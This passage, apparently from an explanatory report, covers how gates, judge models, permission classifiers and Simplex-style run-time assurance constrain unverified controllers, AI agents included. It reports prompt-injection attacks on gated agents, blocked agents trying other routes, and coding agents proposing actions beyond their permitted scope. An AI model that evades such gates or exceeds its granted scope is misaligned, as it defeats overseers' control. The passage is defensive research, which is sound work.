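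*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying permission to one complete action. Every detail that matters, such as a payment's recipient and amount, must be fixed before the decision. The system puts these details into a standard form and computes a fingerprint from them. If the action passes the policy and has the required evidence, such as a valid approval, the system can issue an execution grant for that fingerprint. The grant works once, and it can expire or be revoked. When the agent tries to use it, the gate checks that the action's fingerprint matches the grant's and that the conditions behind the decision still hold. If the account number has changed, the fingerprints won't match and the payment needs a new decision.

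The team, all from one security company, tested the design on financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, the team tried to revoke a grant and use it at the same moment, and each trial ended in a valid state. The team kept the grants in one program's memory for these tests, but a real payment system may spread them across several machines that can lose contact.

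A grant does not show that the manager noticed a wrong account number, or that the payment service will carry out the transfer correctly. Requiring a grant provides no protection if the agent can reach the payment service without one.

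## What can be promised when a gate has to judge meaning?

The assistant's rule against e-mailing personal data to outsiders needs a judge, because no list of patterns captures it. The sentence "our neighbour above the bakery starts chemotherapy on Monday" contains no name, number or address, but anyone who knows the street could learn about one person's health from it. A gate could perfectly enforce a different rule against sending phone numbers and social security numbers, but that rule would allow this sentence.

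A gate that relies on a judge works only as well as that judge. The agent may still propose anything, but someone again has to support a claim about correctness, namely that the judge misses at most a certain share of violations. That is easier than showing the same about the agent, because the judge answers one yes-or-no question and developers can test it on labelled examples.

### Misses against false blocks

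Most judges give each action a score for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for permitted actions and 2.5 for violations. This is a good judge, since it scores a random violation above a random permitted action 96 percent of the time. Its trade-off is steep all the same:

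| Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

These rates are per action. If a hijacked agent makes 20 independent attempts against a gate with a 5 percent miss rate, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

No other way of using this judge's scores can do better than this curve. For each score $s$, consider the ratio

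$\dfrac{\text{probability of } s \text{ among violations}}{\text{probability of } s \text{ among permitted actions}}$

Blocking the scores with the highest ratios first catches a given share of violations while blocking the fewest permitted actions. Any other rule that catches the same share has to replace some of those scores with lower-ratio ones, which blocks more permitted actions. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. A wrapper that rescales the scores or adds random choices can't beat the curve, because it is still a rule for deciding which scores to block.

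Telling a judge where an instruction came from can make its decisions more accurate. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with the same instruction in untrusted text. Only the first version was authorised. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance, because the two calls are identical. Given the instruction's source, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the pairs correctly 97 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56 percent, so providing the information doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it.

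A second judge can also help, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 percent of violations and the gate blocks whatever either one flags. The pair misses 1 percent if their errors are independent, and 10 percent if they always fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a panel of different models on proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5 percent with one judge to 0.3 percent with the panel. However, He and Yu were testing their own system, and their safety results leave out ambiguous cases, where judges are presumably most likely to fail together. They also warn that models trained on similar data tend to share errors.

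### Choosing the threshold

In practice nobody knows the two score distributions, so developers have to set the threshold from examples. Conformal calibration does this in four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate $\delta$, say 5 percent.
2. Collect $n$ actions known to violate the rule, say 99, and have the judge score them.
3. Calculate $k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$, which rounds down to a whole number. Here $k$ is 5.
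4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at least that much.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 percent. This bound holds regardless of the shape of the distributions or the quality of the judge.

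The 5 percent miss rate is an average over possible calibration samples. About one sample in ten of this size would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 8 percent. The guarantee also does not limit false blocks, so a judge that gives random scores would pass calibration by blocking about 95 percent of all actions.

With too few examples, the gate has to block everything. At a 5 percent target, $k$ is zero for any $n$ below 19, so there isn't enough evidence to support any threshold. A target that covers a whole task requires more examples. The simplest way to keep the chance of any miss in 20 actions below 5 percent is to divide the target by 20, which requires at least 399 violating examples. Calibrating on complete runs of the agent avoids the division, but each example then has to be a complete run.

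The most fragile assumption is that violations in use resemble the calibration examples. It can fail when a new tool or group of users is introduced, and attackers will deliberately try to make it fail. Ray found that altering the text a judge sees raised the miss rate of most judges tested. Calibration can allow for this only if someone has established a limit on how much such changes can raise the miss rate, which requires more than finding a few attacks that work.

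### Twenty-three judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal above a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66 to 86 percent. No judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, but the sample was too small to rule out that some were better.

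At a 5 percent miss target, calibration set all 23 judges to block everything. The method needs 19 violations for calibration at that target, but splitting the 35 available evenly between calibration and testing left only 17 or 18. At a 10 percent target, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of permitted requests. At a 20 percent target, it missed 14 percent, but the upper confidence limit was 26 percent, so the results did not confirm even that looser target.

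Some of the judges' errors may be problems with the labels. The judges saw each instruction without its context, and some of the attackers' goals contain no sign that they came from an attacker. Models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. The models might be making the same mistakes, or the labels might depend on facts that aren't in the text, and the experiment can't show which.

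### What the agent does after a block

Scoring a fixed list leaves out the agent's reaction. Ray therefore ran a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo tasks under attack, with 949 runs for each of three set-ups:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

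The stricter gate clearly reduces successful attacks, but it also lowers task completion. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 percent of calls and cut completion from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. A stronger agent would complete more tasks, so the size of these losses may not carry over to current products. The lighter gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

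In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. A blocked agent tries something else, and sometimes this leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Repeated runs also varied slightly for technical reasons, so chance may explain some of these cases.

Recordings of ungated runs cannot predict how a gate will perform, as a simple proof with two agents shows. Each agent's first action is sometimes a violation. If the gate allows that action, both agents then do something harmless. If the gate blocks it, the first agent still continues harmlessly, but the second makes a new proposal that may be another violation. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both agents. But a gate that must catch every violation has to block the second agent again,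 and some of those extra blocks will stop harmless actions. Telling the two agents apart requires running them with the gate on.

### Verified guardrail classifiers

If the judge is a classifier, perhaps someone could prove that it works. *Beyond Red-Teaming* tried this for three classifiers that detect toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a prompt into a list of numbers $x$. A final layer multiplies these by weights $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

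*Beyond Red-Teaming* defines harm through examples. It takes the number lists for 10,000 known toxic prompts and draws a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ in each direction. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$

If even this total gives a score above the threshold, the final layer flags every point in the box. The check is exact and takes almost no computation.

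Every box failed, including sets of smaller boxes drawn around clusters of similar prompts. The single large box was bound to fail because it contained toxic prompts that the classifiers already scored far below the threshold, some as low as 0.002. Ordinary testing would also have found those prompts.

A looser method fits bell curves to the toxic examples and calculates how much of the fitted distribution the classifier flags. The GPT-2 classifier flagged 90 percent, the Llama classifier 80 percent and the BERT classifier 55 percent. These figures depend heavily on the fit. On 100 real toxic prompts, the Llama classifier caught all of them and BERT caught 86. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its certified figure to 100 percent, but it then wrongly blocked 59 of 100 harmless prompts, up from 6.

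The proofs also cover only the classifier's final layer. They leave out the much larger network that turns text into numbers, which is the part a disguised prompt would exploit. They don't apply to kinds of harm missing from the examples. And because a failing point in the box can't be translated back into text, nobody knows whether any prompt would produce it.

### People as judges

Many systems give the decision to a person, who will also miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. Coding agents provide the best data because they ask for permission often. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how carefully users review prompts, since most prompts are for harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly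 all of them too.

The more useful evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding the testers' rejections would have raised that only to 89.6 percent, because they stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed.

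Anthropic ran this study on its own product before making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, with a miss rate of 86 percent, people could do much better and still be poor judges.

People seem to supervise better when prompts are few and plainly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action separately blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach. Another group, who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, blocked about 40 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back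 to them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second reviewer may well approve the one malicious action among the 500. Its results come from modelling rather than observation, but they are consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a prediction that attackers will deliberately wear reviewers down.

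Fatigue is not the only problem with user review. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise an agent whose command is rejected can try to get the same result another way.

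### Classifiers in place of prompts

Coding agents are now moving these decisions from people to models. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version. A quick first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reconsidered everything the first had flagged, cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 percent. That miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

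In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. A sandbox handles most actions, and the reviewer approves about 99 percent of the rest. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

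An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The agents' permission checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of actions that exceeded the task's permitted scope. Codex's checker blocked 7 percent of these actions and 10 percent of permitted ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

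The companies' own tests mostly used actions that were dangerous on their face. Here, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated, such as a rule that the user may delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
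| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold could not have done. A stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

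More context did help once the rules were clear. Across nine models tested with the same procedure, stating the rules cut misses from 58 to 9 percent, and also showing the checker the outputs of earlier tool calls cut them to 2 percent. For example, the checker can't tell whose job 4711 is from a command to cancel it, but an earlier output may include the owner. Anthropic hides these outputs from its classifier because attackers also hide instructions in them. So the information that would improve the checker's trade-off in ordinary use can also make the checker easier to deceive.

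The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will rarely write rules that complete. But the rules helped the agents as well as the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The rules concerned facts such as who owns a file and which project it belongs to. Where a system records those facts reliably, a gate can look them up and enforce the rules exactly, without a judge.

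## How can a machine be kept safe under an unverified controller?

A car keeps moving after a gate blocks a steering command, possibly towards the obstacle it was about to avoid. Braking is often the best response, but a car stopped on a motorway is also in danger, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. A gate for a moving machine therefore needs a recovery function, a simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the gate intervenes. The gate must intervene early enough for this to work. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

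### How late is too late?

The answer depends on what the recovery function can do. Write $s$ for the machine's state, such as its position and speed, $r(s)$ for the command that the recovery function gives in that state, and $F(s,u)$ for the next state after command $u$. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set $R$ as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

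$s \in R \ \Rightarrow\ F(s, r(s)) \in R$

or in words: from any state in the set, the recovery function leads to another state in the set. A machine that starts in $R$ can therefore stay safe indefinitely by following the recovery function. The gate allows a proposed command $u$ only if $F(s,u)$ is still in $R$. Ray's gate used a similar test, since it allowed an action whenever some compliant continuation remained. Here the continuation has to be one that the recovery function will actually carry out.

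Take a car whose recovery function is to brake with deceleration $a$. From speed $v$, it stops after a time $v/a$ at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/2a$. If the system needs a reaction time $\tau$ before the brakes act, the car travels another $v\tau$ first. The gate must intervene before the distance to the obstacle falls below

$d_{\min} = v\tau + \dfrac{v^2}{2a}$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. At twice the speed, it is 180 metres.

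The formula assumes the car holds its speed during the reaction time, but an unverified controller might accelerate. If it can add 3 m/s², the car reaches 21.5 metres per second before it starts braking, and the safe distance rises from 50 to about 57 metres. Engineers who design for this worst case don't have to show anything about the controller, but they do have to show that the brakes work as assumed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 77 metres to stop, so a gate that waits until 50 metres will intervene too late.

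### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered Simplex, the classic design of this kind. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a baseline controller serves as the recovery function. A decision module checks each command and switches control to the baseline controller if the command would take the machine out of the recoverable set. The trusted base includes the decision module and the baseline controller, but not the advanced controller.

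Phan and colleagues list three ways to do the check. If the machine's behaviour is predictable, the decision module can simulate one step ahead. If it isn't, the module can calculate every state the machine might reach in one step. Thirdly, the module can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine can move in one step, and switch whenever the machine leaves the smaller set. This third method requires the least calculation at run time, but it sometimes overrides harmless commands.

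In the original design, the baseline controller stays in control once it has taken over. That is safe, but a rover whose baseline controller only brakes would never reach its destination. Neural Simplex therefore returns control to the neural network when the machine is far enough from the boundary, or when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch soon. While the baseline controller is in control, the system retrains the network, penalizing commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. Safety does not depend on this retraining, because the decision module still checks every command.

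Verifying the baseline controller is the hard part. Engineers have a standard method for this when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) states that no direct method exists for other systems.

### Checking the plan instead of the controller

Black-Box Simplex, the design that Mehmood and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by checking each backup plan just before the machine might need it. A plan is a finite list of commands. It is permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits while it follows the list, and forever afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command. A plan that steers a car to the roadside and stops it could qualify. At each step:

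1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the machine. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it. Otherwise, it keeps the plan it already had.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the remaining commands become the stored plan for the next step.

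The proof of safety is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some step. The module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state. So if the machine starts with a permanently safe plan, it always has one. The proof uses no facts about either controller, and it still holds if a check takes too long, because the module then keeps the old plan.

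A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the advanced controller keeps control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor baseline controller can therefore cause needless interruptions but can't cause a crash.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start around a circle and head for its centre. Their baseline controller used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system in which Bak and Tran found near-collisions. In the first stored plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever. The module accepts a new plan only if no aircraft exceeds its flight limits, every pair stays at least 1,500 feet apart, and the plan ends with the aircraft nearly level and moving away from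 one another.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks alone let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, the standard for a near-collision, when there were three aircraft and when there were 15. With four, they kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let those four fly much closer to their intended straight lines.

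The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model. These checks simulated a single future for each plan, while a real system would have to allow for wind and sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues included such errors in a separate test with seven simulated robots, and the calculation took about two milliseconds. The F-16 model takes much longer to compute. One processor can simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The proof also treats all the aircraft as one system, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that ignores the plan.

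### Correcting a command instead of switching controller

A gate can also replace a single bad command and leave the original controller in charge. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, this gate is called a shield. It replaces each unrecoverable command with a recoverable one, so the controller can learn without crashing.

Phan and colleagues found that training a controller on a shield's replacement commands can leave it dependent on the shield. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, replacing each unrecoverable command and using the replacement as the training example. When they tested these controllers from 1,000 random starting positions without the shield, every run produced an unrecoverable command. Controllers that had instead received a penalty for unrecoverable commands produced none. The result held for two learning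 algorithms, though only on this simple task.

A control barrier function offers a way to make the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. It is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is zero or more when the machine is safe and measures the remaining margin. The gate requires that

$\dfrac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never drops below zero.

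For the braking car, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/2a$. If the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $dh/dt = -v - vu/a$. Putting this into the condition gives

$u \le a\left(\dfrac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$

At 20 metres per second, with $a$ = 5 m/s² and $\gamma$ = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

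| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The gate passes any command within the limit and replaces any other with the limit. Simplex would not intervene until 40 metres and would then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function brakes earlier and more gently. A larger $\gamma$ would delay the intervention.

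Choosing $h$ is difficult for complicated machines. Distance alone would not work for the car, because a car ten metres from a wall may be moving too fast to stop. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate the margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state. The margin is the smallest one that occurs during the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre must also end in a state from which the machine can stay safe. Their system, Guardrails, then blends the two commands:

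$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$

The positive constant $\beta$ sets how sharply control shifts. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

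The best field evidence for run-time assurance comes from aircraft whose unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain ahead. According to Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear.

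The system intervenes only at the last moment, so pilots can fly low without interruption. It can act without information about why the aircraft is diving. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system started the recovery before the student woke up. Pilots can override the system, so it protects a pilot who is unconscious or distracted but not one who insists on descending. A gate over an AI controller could not safely let the controller override it.

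The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s, and that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the company's same figures as a minimum. The true number may well be higher, since Lockheed Martin's page with this count still describes a June 2019 rollout as a future event.

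Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. A list of saves also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities. Even so, a dozen recoveries in service are much stronger evidence than a simulation. They show that a gate can prevent crashes without assuming that the pilot will fly correctly.

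### Test flights on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. Singletary and colleagues flew Guardrails on it in September 2024 while a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary around forbidden airspace and a maximum load of 4 g. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

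Guardrails completed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. But the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the system limited only the load it commanded and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way the simplified model did not predict. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A wider safety margin would deal with the overshoot, but choosing that margin requires knowing how far the model can be wrong.

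Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base describes 21 test flights leading up to dogfights, in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board to take control if anything went wrong, but they never had to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, especially since the team kept changing the software. It is also evidence about the learned controllers and their human supervisors, not about an automatic gate.

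In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and a barrier-function filter made it turn away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a similar real flight, on the X-62A or a Learjet, with a human safety pilot also serving as a backup. The plans include flights with a scripted controller, which can trigger the gate even if the neural network never does.

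### When the monitor has to detect obstacles

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy perception problem because terrain does not move. The system relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains. A car has to detect obstacles that are not on any map, and Bloomfield and Rushby object that this generally takes machine learning.

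Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, respond by giving the monitor an easier question. To avoid hitting something, a car doesn't need to know whether it is a pedestrian, only that it is there. Their monitor uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the reflections into objects. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that this algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

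$y \ge kx + b$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. More distant obstacles have to be taller.

This detection range sets a maximum safe speed. Suppose, for illustration, that $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.2 metres. The monitor is then certain to detect an obstacle one metre high from 40 metres away. With the braking figures used above, a car travelling at about 64 km/h can stop within that distance. For an obstacle half a metre high, the range falls to 15 metres and the maximum safe speed to 36 km/h.

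An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses this monitor to stop the car whenever the learned driving system misses an obstacle that appears critical. The monitor has no lane information, so it also stops the car for vehicles parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned system. The monitor can report a missed obstacle to the learned system and request a new plan, which the monitor checks before use. The learned system sends the monitor the lane boundaries, so the monitor can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in the next lane and ignore the rest.

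Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor from using learned outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues prove that using them is acceptable under their assumptions if neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector feeds into the other. The monitor may not use a component that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is right, the guarantee is the same as for Perception Simplex.

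If both detectors fail, the new design is riskier. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault causes unsafe driving directly, $f_2$ the chance that an obstacle fault does so when nothing catches it, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of unsafe driving is then $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$

with Synergistic Simplex. If the three chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the risk is 20 percent with the old design, 36 percent with the new one and 60 percent without a monitor. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design promises anything in this situation. But the situation may not be rare. In their test system, a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or an unusual scene could mislead both detectors at once, even if neither uses the other's output.

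The designs were tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each set-up. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

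The lane information clearly reduced needless stops. The second test provides little evidence about safety, because the learned system never hit the obstacle beside the lane, even without a monitor. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both monitored systems stopped and ended the run there. In a different simulator, where the learned system could make a new plan, the car got past the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs.

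The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the lane boundaries are correct, and obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It covers a parked lorry but not a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, the kind of case that worries Bloomfield and Rushby. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic and pedestrians as an open problem.

A monitor that has to use learned perception could at least slow the vehicle when perception is uncertain, as it would if the road were blocked. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models, and recommends that perception components report "unknown" in conditions they were not designed for. Slowing down in response to these reports would prevent some collisions but cause more needless braking, and it would not help when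 a component gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

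## Can each action carry its own proof?

A monitor that detects obstacles for itself has to be simple enough to verify and still see well enough to be useful. A different arrangement leaves the difficult work to the unverified system. That system submits evidence with each proposed action, called a certificate, and a small checker decides whether the evidence establishes that the action is safe. Write $a$ for the action, $c$ for the certificate, $C$ for the checker and $S$ for the set of safe actions. The claim is

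$\forall a, c:\ C(a,c) = \text{accept}\ \Rightarrow\ a \in S$

or in words: whatever action and certificate arrive, the checker accepts only if the action is safe. As in the gating claim, the model doesn't appear in the formula. A model that writes bad certificates gets its actions blocked.

Attaching a proof to each action helps when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose the payment assistant may pay a supplier only an amount that exactly settles some of that supplier's unpaid invoices. With 40 unpaid invoices, there are about a trillion possible combinations. But if the assistant lists the invoices it is paying, the gate only has to look them up and check that they add up to the payment. This doesn't work for the personal-data rule, because nobody has stated precisely what a proof would have to show.

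### Programs that arrive with a proof

The idea comes from research on operating systems in the 1990s. A computer's owner may want to run a stranger's program inside the core of the operating system, where it is fast but where one bad memory access can crash the machine. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the stranger supply a formal proof along with the program. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes three stages:

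1. **Certification.** The producer compiles the program and writes a proof that it obeys a safety policy, which the owner has published.
2. **Validation.** The owner's software works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof.
3. **Execution.** The program runs as often as the owner likes, with no further checks.

In the second stage, the software goes through the program one instruction at a time. If an instruction reads memory at address $r + 8$, the statement to be proved includes "$r + 8$ is an address this program may read". At a branch, it includes a condition for each path. Tampering with the program therefore changes the statement, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too.

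A digital signature gives weaker assurance than a proof. It identifies who produced the program, but, as Necula points out, trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With a proof, the owner has to trust only the safety policy and the software that checks the proof. The producer has to generate the proof, which Necula and Lee call the main practical difficulty. In mathematics, AI systems can now do much of that work.

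### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

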